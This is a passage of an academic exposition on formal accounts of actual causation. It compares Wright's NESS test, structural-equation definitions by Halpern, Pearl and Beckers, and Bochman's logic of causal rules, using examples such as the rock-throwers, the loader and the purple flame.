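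F = L ∨ M.

If a fire needs both L and M, the equation is F = L ∧ M. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The values of L and M set the value of F, but a fire that starts in some other way does not set L or M to 1. The equation therefore has a direction, which the modeller stipulates, whereas regularity theorists tried to find it in the form of Mackie's biconditionals.

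Factors outside the model determine whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops the match. *Exogenous* variables represent these factors, and a setting of these variables is a *context*. None of the models below contains a causal loop, so in each context the equations give every other variable exactly one value.

An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose lightning struck and the arsonist dropped a match. If we set L to 0, F is still 1 because of the match. If we set both L and M to 0, F is 0. If we instead set F to 0, as firefighters might, L and M remain 1. An intervention on an effect never changes its causes, so the equations do not support the contraposed inferences that caused trouble for logical sufficiency.

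The choice of variables serves much of the purpose of Mackie's causal field. Oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in a model that leaves it out or treats it as exogenous, but someone studying fires on Mount Everest might well include it as an endogenous variable. Halpern thinks that many disagreements about causes are really disagreements about models, and he does not claim that the equations can determine which model is right.

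The geneticist Sewall Wright (not the Wright who developed the NESS test) used structural equations in the 1920s, and they later spread to fields such as econometrics and epidemiology. Hitchcock (2021) credits Pearl with introducing their use to determine what caused what in a single episode.

Most definitions of actual causation in this framework follow Halpern and Pearl's approach. When lightning (L) and a match (M) are both present, the fire depends on neither. But if we intervene to set M to 0, the fire does depend on the lightning, so Halpern and Pearl count the lightning as a cause. Their 2001 and 2005 definitions and Halpern's simpler *modified* definition of 2015 differ over which interventions to allow. The modified definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so we cannot set M to 0 when testing the lightning alone. Instead, it allows several events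 to be a cause together. The fire disappears if we change both L and M but not if we change only one, so the pair is a *minimal cause*, meaning that no smaller part of it would do. Halpern suggests counting each member of a minimal cause as a cause.

### A chain of necessary elements

Beckers treats a structural equation as a bundle of Wright's causal laws. F = L ∨ M, for example, combines a law that lightning produces fire with a law that a dropped match does. Three definitions then turn the NESS test into a test on equations, with the exogenous variables held at their actual values:

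1. *Sufficiency.* A set of values is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whenever the variables in the set have those values, whatever values the remaining variables have.
2. *Direct NESS cause.* C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if there is a set W of actual values such that C = c and W together are sufficient for E = e, and W alone is not.
3. *NESS cause.* C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

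The second definition repeats the three clauses of Wright's test, and the third definition comes from Wright's later requirement that each step be an instance of a causal law. Lightning and the match are both direct NESS causes of the forest fire, because each is sufficient for it and the empty set is not.

Beckers shows how the test differs from the but-for test with an equation that fits Mackie's crime. Smith and Jones act (A), conditions allow them to succeed (X), and their boss has backup arrangements in place (Z). The crime happens (E) by one of two routes:

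E = (A ∧ X) ∨ (¬A ∧ Z)

The crime does not depend on what Smith and Jones do. But A = 1 and X = 1 are together sufficient for it, and X = 1 alone is not, so their act (A = 1) is a direct NESS cause.

Unfortunately, the backup arrangements, Z = 1, also pass the test, because X = 1 and Z = 1 together guarantee the crime whatever A is, and X = 1 alone does not. The same sufficient condition, X ∧ Z, undermined Mackie's treatment of this case. The usual remedy is to add a variable. Let R be 1 if the boss's other men commit the crime, so that R = ¬A ∧ Z and E = (A ∧ X) ∨ R. The backup arrangements can now affect the crime only through R, and R is 0. But the modeler has to know that R belongs in the model.

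### Two rock-throwers

The standard test case for preemption in this literature comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's passes through the place where the bottle was. Halpern and Pearl model the case with five variables: whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT), whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH), whether Billy's does (BH) and whether the bottle shatters (BS).

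SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = BH ∨ SH

Since both of them throw, ST, BT, SH and BS are 1, and BH is 0. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test. It passes the NESS test in two steps:

1. ST = 1 is sufficient for SH = 1, and the empty set is not.
2. SH = 1 is sufficient for BS = 1, and the empty set is not.

A chain from Billy's throw would have to go through BH, because BT appears in no other equation. But BH is 0, and throwing a rock never helps to make BH 0. So there is no chain from Billy's throw, and his throw is not a cause.

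The example of Paula's poisoned tea has the same structure, with the poison in place of Billy's rock and Sharon's bullet in place of Suzy's rock. Halpern's argument that the poisoned tea was sufficient for Victoria's death combines several equations. Beckers's definition requires the poisoning to bring about the next event leading to her death, and it did not, because she was already dead.

The result depends on including SH and BH. If we described the case only by BS = ST ∨ BT, both throws would be causes, as in symmetric overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl's definitions have the same limitation. They count Suzy's throw as a cause because the shattering depends on it once we hold BH at 0, which we cannot do in a model without BH. We can include SH and BH without already knowing who broke the bottle, since a slow-motion film could show which rock hit it.

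### When Suzy does not throw

Now suppose that Suzy keeps her rock and Billy throws his. ST and SH are 0, while BT, BH and BS are 1. Billy's throw is a NESS cause of the shattering, as it should be. But there is another chain:

1. ST = 0 is sufficient for SH = 0.
2. SH = 0 and BT = 1 are together sufficient for BH = 1, and BT = 1 alone is not.
3. BH = 1 is sufficient for BS = 1.

Suzy's not throwing is therefore a cause of the shattering. Her throwing was also a cause when she did throw, so she causes the bottle to shatter whatever she does. Beckers calls this result unacceptable.

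The problem comes from allowing causes to form chains. It also arises in the example of the hiker who ducks under a boulder. The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking keeps the hiker unhurt, so the boulder is a NESS cause of the hiker's being unhurt. We could avoid this by counting only direct causes, but then Suzy's throw would not be a cause either, because it acts through SH.

Beckers and the computer scientist Joost Vennekens had earlier developed a definition that adds a counterfactual condition. It turned out to be equivalent to saying that C = c is a NESS cause of the effect and that some other value of C would not have been. They had not noticed the connection with Wright when they developed it. Their condition rules out Suzy's not throwing as a cause, because her throwing would also have been a NESS cause of the shattering. It also rules out her throw in the original story, because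 her not throwing would have been a NESS cause too, so the definition loses the verdict that makes the NESS test attractive in cases of preemption.

The *Counterfactual NESS* definition weakens this condition by comparing the paths that the two chains take. A path is the list of variables between the cause and the effect. C = c is a cause of E = e if and only if

1. C = c is a NESS cause of E = e along some path; and
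2. for some other value of C, that value would not have been a NESS cause of E = e along this path or along any path made up only of variables on it.

| What Suzy does | Path to the shattering | Path if she had done otherwise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She throws | SH | SH, BH | Cause, because BH is not on the actual path |
| She does not throw | SH, BH | SH | Not a cause, because SH is on the actual path |

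Suzy's throw affects how the bottle breaks but not whether it breaks. If she throws, the bottle breaks through SH alone, whereas if she doesn't, it breaks only with the help of Billy's rock.

However, this repair can fail when the model describes one of the two routes in more detail. Suppose we add a variable for whether Suzy's rock cracks the glass (SC), with SC = SH and BS = BH ∨ SC. The path from throwing is now SH, SC and the path from not throwing is still SH, BH. Neither path contains all the variables of the other, so Suzy's not throwing becomes a cause again, even though nothing about the rocks or the bottle has changed.

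### Three principles

Beckers suspects that Wright's doubts about structural equations come from running several ideas together, and separates three principles that the Halpern–Pearl definitions accept:

- *Dependence*: if E = e counterfactually depends on C = c, then C = c is a cause of E = e.
- *Counterfactual*: if C = c is a cause of E = e, then some other value of C would not have been sufficient for E = e.
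- *Interventionism*: C = c is a cause of E = e if and only if E = e counterfactually depends on C = c under some intervention that meets certain further conditions.

A definition can use structural equations without accepting all three:

| Definition | Dependence | Counterfactual | Interventionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl definitions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NESS | Yes | No | No |
| Beckers and Vennekens | Yes | Yes | No |
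| Counterfactual NESS | Yes | Yes | No |

The NESS definition satisfies Dependence because a change in C can alter E only through the equations between them. Beckers and Vennekens proved the more exact result that E = e depends on C = c (that is, C = c is a but-for cause of E = e) if and only if C = c is a NESS cause of E = e *and* some other value of C would have been a NESS cause of a different value of E.

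The boulder example shows why the NESS definition violates the other two principles. Let C be 1 if a boulder comes, D be 1 if the hiker ducks and E be 1 if the hiker is unhurt, with D = C and E = D ∨ ¬C. The boulder is a NESS cause of E = 1, but the absence of a boulder would also have been sufficient for E = 1. Intervening on D does not make the boulder necessary for E = 1, because the hiker is unhurt with or without the boulder if we make them duck, and only without it if we prevent them from ducking.

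The Counterfactual NESS definition correctly implies that the boulder is not a cause. If there had been no boulder, its absence would have led directly to the hiker's being unhurt, with no variable in between, and this empty path counts as part of any other path.

But the definition gives a different answer if two boulders come at once and either is enough to make the hiker duck. Without one of them, the hiker would still have ducked because of the other, so the absence of that one boulder would have contributed nothing to the hiker's safety. The contrast that ruled out the lone boulder is therefore missing, and each boulder counts as a cause of the hiker's safety. Yet no intervention, permitted or forbidden, would make the hiker safe with one of the boulders but hurt without it. Beckers uses a similar abstract model to prove that the definition violates Interventionism and treats the violation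 as harmless, but the boulder example suggests that it is not.

In other cases, rejecting Interventionism is an advantage. Beckers gives the equations

E = (C ∧ D) ∨ A

A = ¬D

and we can attach them to a story that Halpern tells about a prisoner. Carl loads Dora's gun (C = 1). Dora does not fire it (D = 0). Alan, who has a loaded gun of his own and fires if Dora does not, shoots the prisoner dead (A = 1 and E = 1).

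Carl's loading the gun (C = 1) is not a NESS cause of the death. A = 1 is sufficient by itself, so C = 1 is unnecessary in any set that contains A = 1. Without A = 1, the set can contain only C = 1 and D = 0, and a loaded gun that nobody fires is not sufficient for a death.

Most Halpern–Pearl definitions nevertheless count Carl's loading of Dora's gun as a cause. If we intervene to make Dora fire, Alan does not fire, and the prisoner dies only if Carl has loaded her gun. The 2005 definition also requires that, with her gun loaded, the prisoner still die if we leave out this intervention or hold Alan's firing at its actual value, and he does. The modified definition gives the same result because the prisoner would have lived if Carl had not loaded the gun and Dora had fired it, but changing only one of these facts would not have saved him.

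The NESS verdict is better, since Dora's gun played no part in the death. The Halpern–Pearl definitions go wrong by counting Carl's act as a cause because it would have mattered in a hypothetical situation. The NESS definition requires his act to complete a set of conditions that actually held.

### Earlier attempts

Beckers rejects three earlier attempts to formalize the NESS test as inaccurate. One, by Alexander Bochman, uses a logic of causal rules instead of structural equations.

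Baldwin and Neufeld suggested in 2004 that a modified version of Halpern and Pearl's definition would fit the intuitions behind the NESS test. Beckers objects that their verdicts depend on how one writes an equation. Suppose a fire (E) needs both a spark (A) and fuel (B), and neither is present. The NESS definition counts each absence as a cause of there being no fire. Baldwin and Neufeld's definition counts neither absence as a cause if the equation is E = A ∧ B, but counts both if it is written equivalently as ¬E = ¬A ∨ ¬B. Beckers also objects that their definition satisfies Interventionism, which Wright rejects. Halpern reads the 2004 paper differently, as apparently retracting Baldwin and Neufeld's earlier claim that causal models could express the NESS test.

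The objection about wording is fair in this example, and one advantage of structural equations is that they don't depend on wording. The blue-shirt trick relied on rewriting a condition, and an equation gives the same values in any equivalent form. But ignoring the wording also discards information. The equation for Smith and Jones's crime, as written, lists two routes, and a reader would naturally take each as one of Wright's causal laws. The function itself does not distinguish those routes from X ∧ Z, which is why the boss's idle arrangements passed the test.

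Halpern's version, the *causal NESS test*, strengthens the simple definition of sufficiency, which requires the effect to follow in every context. A set is *strongly sufficient* for an effect if it remains sufficient whenever we add other facts that actually held. A cause must be a necessary element of a strongly sufficient set of actual values.

With the added facts, Paula's poisoning of Victoria is not strongly sufficient for her death. Halpern includes a variable for whether Victoria stays alive until the poison would kill her and dies then. Sharon's shot makes this variable 0. Once we add that fact, the poisoning no longer guarantees Victoria's death, because there are contexts in which Sharon does not shoot and the poison does not work on schedule.

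Halpern's test agrees with the 2005 definition on every example in the paper that introduced it, but requiring sufficiency in *every* context is very demanding. Suppose officials would call off an election in bad weather, and the model treats the weather as part of the context. No set of votes is sufficient for victory in every context, so under the test, a candidate's win on a sunny day has no cause. Halpern concedes that this is arguably a defect, and also considers a version that requires sufficiency in only some contexts.

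Beckers's main objection is that Halpern's test violates Dependence. A trainee assassin has orders to shoot a victim, and his supervisor will shoot if he loses his nerve. He loses his nerve, and she shoots and kills the victim. The death depends on her shot, since nobody else fired. But in this model the victim dies in every context, so the empty set is strongly sufficient for the death. Her shot therefore cannot be a necessary element of any sufficient set, and neither can anything else, so the death has no cause under Halpern's test.

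This is good evidence against the test as an interpretation of Wright, who says courts can stop once conduct passes the but-for test. Beckers also suspects that Halpern's test does not allow causes to form chains. Halpern confirmed that he did not intend it to, although Beckers found no example in which a chain fails.

### Six kinds of sufficiency

In a companion paper, Beckers sets Wright's own wording aside and asks how many reasonable definitions one could build from the idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set. Pearl had begun with this idea before turning to much more complicated notions. Beckers distinguishes three strengths of sufficiency:

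- *Weak*: if we set the cause to its value and leave everything else alone, the effect follows.
- *Direct*: the effect follows whatever values we give all the other variables.
- *Strong*: the set fixes every variable in some network leading to the effect, including the effect itself, whatever values we give the variables outside the network.

Suppose that X causes A and A causes Y. X = 1 is strongly sufficient for Y = 1, because it fixes both A and Y, but it is not directly sufficient, because we could intervene to set A to 0. Strong sufficiency is equivalent to a chain of directly sufficient steps, so it is weaker than direct sufficiency but stronger than weak sufficiency. In the rock-throwing model, Billy's throw is weakly sufficient for the shattering, since either his rock or Suzy's will break the bottle. It is not strongly sufficient, because it does not determine which rock hits.

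Each kind of sufficiency can hold in the actual context or in every context, which makes six notions. Necessity has two readings, which doubles the number of definitions to twelve. On the *contrastive* reading, the set would not have been sufficient with some other value of the cause in place of the actual one. On the *minimal* reading, the set is not sufficient once we delete the cause from it. Strevens relied on the same difference, between imagining a condition away and deleting it, when he defended Mackie.

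Several of the twelve are equivalent, and one is impossible to satisfy:

| Sufficiency | With contrastive necessity | With minimal necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, actual context | The modified Halpern–Pearl definition | Impossible to satisfy |
| Weak, every context | Counts Billy's throw as a cause | Misses some but-for causes |
| Strong, either context | The definition Beckers prefers | Counts a railway switch as a cause of the train's arrival |
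| Direct, either context | Counts only causes in the effect's own equation | The same definition |

One definition cannot be satisfied because it requires that the effect not follow when we intervene only to hold some variables at their actual values. Such an intervention changes nothing, so the effect still occurs.

Beckers thinks the first entry in the table vindicates Pearl's original idea. The modified definition does not explicitly refer to sufficiency, but it is one way of making the NESS idea precise. The 2001 and 2005 definitions are not equivalent to any of the twelve.

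That leaves the modified definition and the one that combines strong sufficiency with contrastive necessity. Under the second, X = x is a cause of Y = y if, together with some actual values, it is strongly sufficient for Y = y along some network, and some other value of X would not have been sufficient along that network or any part of it. Beckers also requires that a cause contain no redundant members. The Counterfactual NESS definition closely resembles this one, and Beckers describes it as in many ways a simplification.

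Beckers prefers it partly because of an example in which five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it, so the group goes. The modified definition counts all five votes as causes, including the three against. Halpern agrees that this is wrong but would correct it by adding variables to the model. Beckers's preferred definition counts only the first two votes as causes, without added variables.

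In an example from a review by Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone, they always obey, and any one of the shots would have been fatal. With a single follower, the equations are Y = X ∨ D and X = D, where D is the leader's action, X is the follower's, and Y is the victim's death. The modified definition counts the leader as a cause because changing D alone saves the victim, since the follower then does not shoot either. It does not count the follower, because changing X alone does not save the victim, and the pair of X and D is not minimal when changing D is enough. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable". The follower's bullet was fatal too, so this looks like ordinary overdetermination, and separating causation from blame, as Wright often does, does not seem to answer the objection.

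The story of Carl, Dora and Alan provides a more systematic comparison. In each version, Carl loads Dora's gun, Alan fires his own, and the prisoner dies. The versions differ in whether Dora fires and in whether her decision and Alan's affect each other. The table shows whether each definition counts Carl's loading the gun as a cause:

| Dora's and Alan's decisions | Does Dora fire? | 2001 | 2005 | Modified | Beckers's preferred |
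|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dora does what Alan does | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alan does what Dora does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dora does the opposite of Alan | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alan does the opposite of Dora | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The 2001 definition is consistent only because it always counts Carl as a cause. Under the 2005 and modified definitions, whether Carl is a cause depends on who was following whom, even when the same guns fired. Beckers's preferred definition counts Carl as a cause if and only if Dora fired the gun he had loaded. Beckers allows that someone might find a rationale for the other patterns, but it is hard to see what it could be.

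The preferred definition is still sensitive to the choice of variables. It too counts Suzy's not throwing as a cause of the shattering if we add a variable for the crack in the glass to the rock-throwing model.

### Monotone models

The definitions' results differ much less when no equation contains a "not". A model is *monotone* if changing a variable from 0 to 1 never changes another variable from 1 to 0. The forest fire model is monotone, because adding lightning or a match can start a fire but never prevent one. The rock-throwing model is not, because a hit by Suzy's rock prevents a hit by Billy's.

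Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system for deciding who was responsible when a group of AI-controlled machines causes harm. The system uses the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of causation. To connect this definition with legal practice, they prove that in monotone models the NESS causes are exactly the members of its minimal causes.

In Wright's example of seven polluters, any five of whom were enough to cause the injury, each polluter is a NESS cause. Under the modified definition, a minimal cause is a set of three polluters, because at least three must be removed to leave fewer than five. Every polluter belongs to some of the 35 such sets, so each is also part of a minimal cause. *Audita* also measures responsibility by the size of the smallest minimal cause, which would give each polluter a degree of one third.

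The proof generalises this example:

1. Removing conditions in a monotone model can only turn other variables off. Holding some of those variables at their actual values can only keep the effect going, so it never helps to show that something is a cause, and we can ignore it.
2. A set of conditions is then a cause if removing it breaks every minimally sufficient set. It must contain at least one member of each.
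3. If the cause is minimal, each of its members must be the only one that breaks some sufficient set, or we could leave it out. Each member therefore belongs to a minimally sufficient set and is a NESS cause.
4. Conversely, take any NESS cause and a minimally sufficient set that contains it. Every other minimally sufficient set has a member outside this one, since no minimally sufficient set contains another. The NESS cause and these outside members together break every set. We can then drop whatever is redundant, but never the NESS cause, because nothing else in the collection breaks its own set.

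The second step assumes that removing one condition leaves the others in place, which monotonicity does not guarantee. The assumption fails in the gang example, even though both equations are monotone. The follower's shot is a NESS cause because it is sufficient for the death by itself. But the shot is not part of any minimal cause, because removing the leader's action also removes the follower's. The result therefore holds when the candidate causes do not depend on one another, as with independent polluters or fires that start separately.

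Before building the model, *Audita* also discards any command whose effects never reached the outcome, and so avoids preemption. In cases like Wright's poisoned tea, the system therefore has to exclude the poison before it applies the modified definition, and the theorem provides no method for doing so.

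## The NESS test in a logic of causal rules

A structural equation combines every way of producing an effect into one function, so it does not record which way operated in a particular case. This is why the boss's unused backup arrangements counted as a cause of Smith and Jones's crime until the modeller added a variable. In *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting* (2018), Alexander Bochman instead writes each way of producing the effect as a separate rule and applies the NESS test only to the rules that operated.

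### Causal rules

Bochman uses the causal calculus, a logic that McCain and Turner introduced in 1997 for reasoning about actions and change in artificial intelligence. Its basic unit is a causal rule, A ⇒ B, which Bochman reads as "A causes B". We can derive new rules from old ones by principles that mostly resemble those of ordinary logic:

- *Strengthening*: a rule B ⇒ C still holds if we replace B with anything that entails it.
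- *Weakening*: a rule A ⇒ B still holds if we replace B with anything it entails.
- *And*: two rules with the same antecedent, such as A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, combine into A ⇒ B ∧ C.
- *Cut*: given A ⇒ B, we can drop B from the antecedent of A ∧ B ⇒ C, which leaves A ⇒ C.
- *Or*: two rules with the same consequent, such as A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, combine into A ∨ B ⇒ C.

Cut allows rules to form chains. If a short circuit causes a fire and a fire causes an alarm, then the short circuit causes the alarm.

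This logic lacks two principles of ordinary logic, reflexivity and contraposition. Reflexivity would make A ⇒ A true for every A. "If there is a fire, there is a fire" is trivially true, but a fire does not cause itself. Wright, too, excluded contraposition by giving causal laws a direction.

Reading A ⇒ B as "A causes B" is a little misleading. In a 2022 review of Bochman's book *A Logical Theory of Causality*, Jiji Zhang points out that people are reluctant to say that smoking with glasses on causes heart disease, because the glasses are irrelevant. But if smoking ⇒ heart disease, then Strengthening yields (smoking with glasses on) ⇒ heart disease. Zhang therefore suggests reading A ⇒ B as "A is causally sufficient for B". On this reading, the calculus provides the notion of causal sufficiency that Wright and Strevens needed, and the definition of an actual cause must exclude irrelevant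 conditions.

### Worlds in which every fact has a cause

A *world* specifies whether each factor in the model is present or absent. The rules allow a world only if everything they yield from its facts is also a fact in that world, and every fact has a cause among those facts. Bochman takes the second requirement from Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, that nothing happens without a reason.

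The forest fire shows how to turn an equation into rules. The equation F = L ∨ M determines both when there is a fire (F) and when there is none, so it becomes

L ⇒ F

M ⇒ F

¬L ∧ ¬M ⇒ ¬F.

The model does not explain why lightning struck (L) or why the arsonist dropped a match (M), but the calculus still requires these facts to have causes. The translation therefore adds the rules L ⇒ L and ¬L ⇒ ¬L, and the same pair for M. These rules exempt the exogenous factors from further explanation; they do not mean that lightning causes itself.

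A world with lightning and no fire is not admissible, because L ⇒ F yields a fire. A world with a fire but neither lightning nor a match is also not admissible, because nothing in it causes the fire. Four worlds remain, one for each combination of lightning and match, and they are exactly the solutions of the equation. Bochman and Vladimir Lifschitz proved in 2015 that the admissible worlds are exactly the solutions for every structural-equation model with two-valued variables.

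Requiring a cause for every fact makes some conclusions provisional. Given the rules above, someone who sees a fire can conclude that there was lightning or a match. If we then add a rule that volcanoes cause fires, the conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a premise never invalidates an earlier conclusion. Mackie's reasoning from a burned house to a short circuit was also provisional, because it assumed that the list of alternatives was complete.

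Facts can also meet the requirement by explaining each other in a circle. Suppose that each of two neighbouring barns catches fire whenever the other burns. The rules then allow a world in which both barns burn although nothing set either alight. In *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025) follow Aristotle in holding that circular arguments explain nothing. They keep the causal rules but require every explanation to start from *external premises*, which are facts that need no explanation within a given field. The models below contain no loops, so they avoid this problem.

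### The definition of an actual cause

Bochman's definition applies to rules of a restricted form. Each rule leads from one or more *literals*, joined by "and", to a single literal, where a literal is a factor or its absence. No rule may follow from the others. Given such a set of rules and the actual world, we find the causes of an effect E in two steps:

1. Keep only the *active* rules, those whose antecedent is entirely true in the actual world.
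2. Count C as an actual cause of E if there is some set of facts W such that the active rules lead from C and W together to E, but not from W alone.

The second step is Wright's test almost word for word, except that "sufficient" means that a chain of active causal rules leads to the effect.

Consider the crime again. Smith and Jones act (A), conditions allow them to succeed (X), and the boss has backup arrangements (Z):

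A ∧ X ⇒ E

¬A ∧ Z ⇒ E

Since Smith and Jones acted, only the first rule is active. Their act and X together yield the crime, and X alone does not, so the act was a cause. The backup arrangements appear in no active rule, so they were not causes. This is the right result, and it did not require adding a variable for whether the boss's other men committed the crime.

The structural-equation version went wrong because X and Z together guarantee the crime. To derive X ∧ Z ⇒ E from the rules, we have to reason by cases. The crime happens by the first rule if Smith and Jones act, and by the second if they do not. This reasoning relies on Or, and we can't use it once we discard the second rule. Bochman proves that, in general, using only the active rules gives the same verdicts as keeping all the rules and giving up Or. This makes sense for actual causation, because reasoning by cases tells us what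 would happen either way, and only one of the cases occurred on a particular occasion.

### The loader

The story of Carl, Dora and Alan, in the version where Dora and Alan decide independently, comes from a firing-squad example by Hopkins and Pearl. Carl loads Dora's gun (C), Dora does not fire it (¬D), and Alan shoots the prisoner dead with his own gun (A and E). The equation E = (C ∧ D) ∨ A becomes

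C ∧ D ⇒ E

A ⇒ E

¬C ∧ ¬A ⇒ ¬E

¬D ∧ ¬A ⇒ ¬E.

Only A ⇒ E is active, so Alan's shot caused the death and Carl's loading of the gun did not. Dora could have fired, and that possibility led to the wrong result under Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition, but it is irrelevant here because the rule describing it is not active.

### The inevitable shock

Two people each control a switch, and a third person receives a shock if and only if the switches are in the same position. The first person flips her switch (A). This forces the second to flip hers (B), and the third gets a shock (S). The rules are

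A ⇒ B and ¬A ⇒ ¬B

A ∧ B ⇒ S and ¬A ∧ ¬B ⇒ S

A ∧ ¬B ⇒ ¬S and ¬A ∧ B ⇒ ¬S.

In the actual world two rules are active, A ⇒ B and A ∧ B ⇒ S. By Cut, they yield A ⇒ S, so the first flip, A, was a cause of the shock, S. The second flip, B, can lead to the shock only together with A, but A leads to the shock on its own because it brings about B. B is therefore redundant in every set that yields S, so the second flip was not a cause.

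The but-for test gives the opposite answer about both people. If the first person had left her switch alone, the second would have done the same, and the switches would still have matched. But if the second switch had stayed where it was even though the first was flipped, there would have been no shock. Bochman considers his verdict more discriminating than the counterfactual one because the rules are equivalent, without Or, to a set in which A causes B and S separately, so that the second flip and the shock are two effects of a common cause.

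### The purple flame

Jones puts potassium salts (P) into a hot fire (H). The salts turn the flame purple (V), and the flame ignites some flammable material (I), which an ordinary flame would also have done. The active rules are

P ∧ H ⇒ V

H ⇒ I

V ⇒ I.

The salts are a cause of the purple flame, since H alone does not yield V. The purple flame is a cause of the ignition, since V yields I and the empty set does not. But the salts are not a cause of the ignition, because they can lead to it only together with the fire, which leads to it without them. Actual causation is therefore not transitive on this account, even though the rules form chains.

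The verdict about the salts is correct, though one could also question the rule V ⇒ I. The purple flame ignites the material because it is hot, not because it is purple, and without this rule there would be no puzzle. The example also shows that a causal claim can be provisional. If we had left out H ⇒ I, the salts would have counted as a cause of the ignition, and adding the rule would have made us withdraw the claim.

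The table compares Bochman's verdicts with those of the NESS definition that Beckers built from chains of direct causes, and with the but-for test:

| Candidate cause | Effect | Bochman | Chained NESS | But-for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl's loading the gun | Death | No | No | No |
| The first flip | Shock | Yes | Yes | No |
| The second flip | Shock | No | Yes | Yes |
| The salts | Ignition | No | Yes | No |

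### How the rules are written

The restrictions on the form of the rules affect what counts as a cause. Suppose we add X ∧ Z ⇒ E to the rules for Smith and Jones's crime. This rule follows from the other two, so it does not change what the rules predict. But X and Z were both present, so the new rule is active, and Z is a necessary part of its antecedent. The boss's idle arrangements therefore count as a cause again. Bochman gives the example of a man who is pushed in front of a truck and would otherwise have been hit by a bus. With the redundant rule, the bus counts as a cause of his death.

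Allowing "or" in the conditions is even worse, because it permits the blue-shirt trick from Fumerton and Kress. If C is a cause of E and R is any other fact, we can replace C with ¬R ∨ C in the set of facts, and R then counts as a cause of E. Requiring literals blocks this, but someone could still invent a new word for ¬R ∨ C. The only way to exclude that word is for the modeller to judge that no causal mechanism corresponds to it.

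Bochman concedes that the definition inherits this sensitivity from the INUS condition, but suggests that it may be a feature of actual causation itself. Counterfactual theories impose similar restrictions. Lewis, for example, applied his only to events, and philosophers still disagree about whether absences can be causes, let alone "disjunctive events". The problem may still matter even though rival theories share it.

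A companion paper, Bochman's *On Laws and Counterfactuals in Causal Reasoning* (2018), gives a better defence. It uses an example that the philosopher Tim Maudlin based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which whether a square on a grid is occupied at the next moment depends on which squares in the 3-by-3 block around it are occupied now. Suppose two patterns differ only in whether one corner is occupied, and both lead to an occupied central square. There may be a single law that ignores the corner, or two laws, one for each state of the corner. Both possibilities support the same claims about what would happen in any arrangement. But if the corner was occupied, it seems natural to count it among the causes if there are two laws, and not if there is one.

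On this view, differently written rules can describe different mechanisms, even if they make the same predictions. Bochman applies the idea to the desert traveller. Let P be the poisoning of the water, K the emptying of the keg and D the traveller's death. Each of these pairs of rules makes death follow whenever at least one enemy acts:

| Rules | Causes of death when both enemies act |
|---|---|
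| K ⇒ D and P ⇒ D | Both |
| K ⇒ D and ¬K ∧ P ⇒ D | Emptying the keg |
| P ⇒ D and ¬P ∧ K ⇒ D | Poisoning the water |

We can derive any of these pairs from any other using Or. None of them contains a redundant rule, so the non-redundancy requirement does not determine which to use. Bochman uses the middle pair and a rule for survival, and gets Wright's answer. Pearl had needed extra variables for cyanide and dehydration to get the same answer.

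Whether this is a defect depends on how the modeller chose the rules. Poison in a keg can kill a traveller only if there is still water to drink, and we know this without knowing how this traveller died, so the condition ¬K belongs in the rule about poison. The condition ¬P in the rule about emptying the keg has no such justification, since thirst kills whether or not the lost water was poisoned. The difference between these rules therefore reflects a real difference between the two causes. Bochman also offers a shorter model of the two rock-throwers, in which Billy's throw breaks the bottle on condition that Suzy does not throw. But Suzy's throw interferes with Billy's only if her rock arrives first, so this rule already contains the answer that the test was supposed to give. The longer model, with variables for which rock hits, is preferable because someone could check it against a film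 of the throws.

Zhang also doubts the intuition behind Maudlin's example. If a railway switch sends a train along one of two tracks to the same station, and we write one rule for each track, Bochman's definition counts the position of the switch as a cause of the train's arrival. Zhang thinks it perfectly reasonable to deny that a factor is a cause if it could not make a difference to the effect in any circumstances. Zhang also asks why there could not be one mechanism by which Q produces an effect and another by which P and Q together produce it. Bochman's requirement of non-redundancy excludes the second mechanism, because Strengthening derives it from the first. The theory therefore already relies on the idea that a mechanism contains only what makes a difference, and Bochman needs a reason for not applying it to the switch.

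However, applying it by restoring the Or rule would let us derive X ∧ Z ⇒ E in the case of Smith and Jones, which would make the boss's arrangements a cause again. Excluding both the switch and the idle arrangements as causes requires either extra variables or a more selective rule.

### Is it still the NESS test?

Beckers rejects the definition as a formalisation of Wright's test because it is not transitive and because it violates the principle of Dependence. The shock depends on the second flip, but the definition does not count that flip as a cause of the shock.

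Wright's writings do not settle whether causation is transitive. The test's three clauses require a cause to be necessary for the sufficiency of a set that is sufficient for *the consequence*. The potassium salts are not necessary for the sufficiency of any set that leads to the ignition, so Bochman applies these clauses correctly. But Wright later described causation as a series of steps, each an instance of a causal law. The salts help satisfy a law about purple flames, and a purple flame satisfies a law about ignition. Beckers follows this description, on which the salts belong to the series.

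Excluding the salts counts in favour of Bochman's version, since it is very implausible that they caused the ignition. But giving up transitivity does not remove the other awkward results of chaining. The boulder that makes a hiker duck still counts as a cause of the hiker's being unhurt, because the active rules lead from the boulder to the ducking and from the ducking to safety, and no other active rule leads to safety. Similarly, suppose a backup will poison a victim's coffee if an assassin does not. The assassin counts as causing the death by poisoning the coffee, but also by not poisoning it, since this prompts the backup to act.

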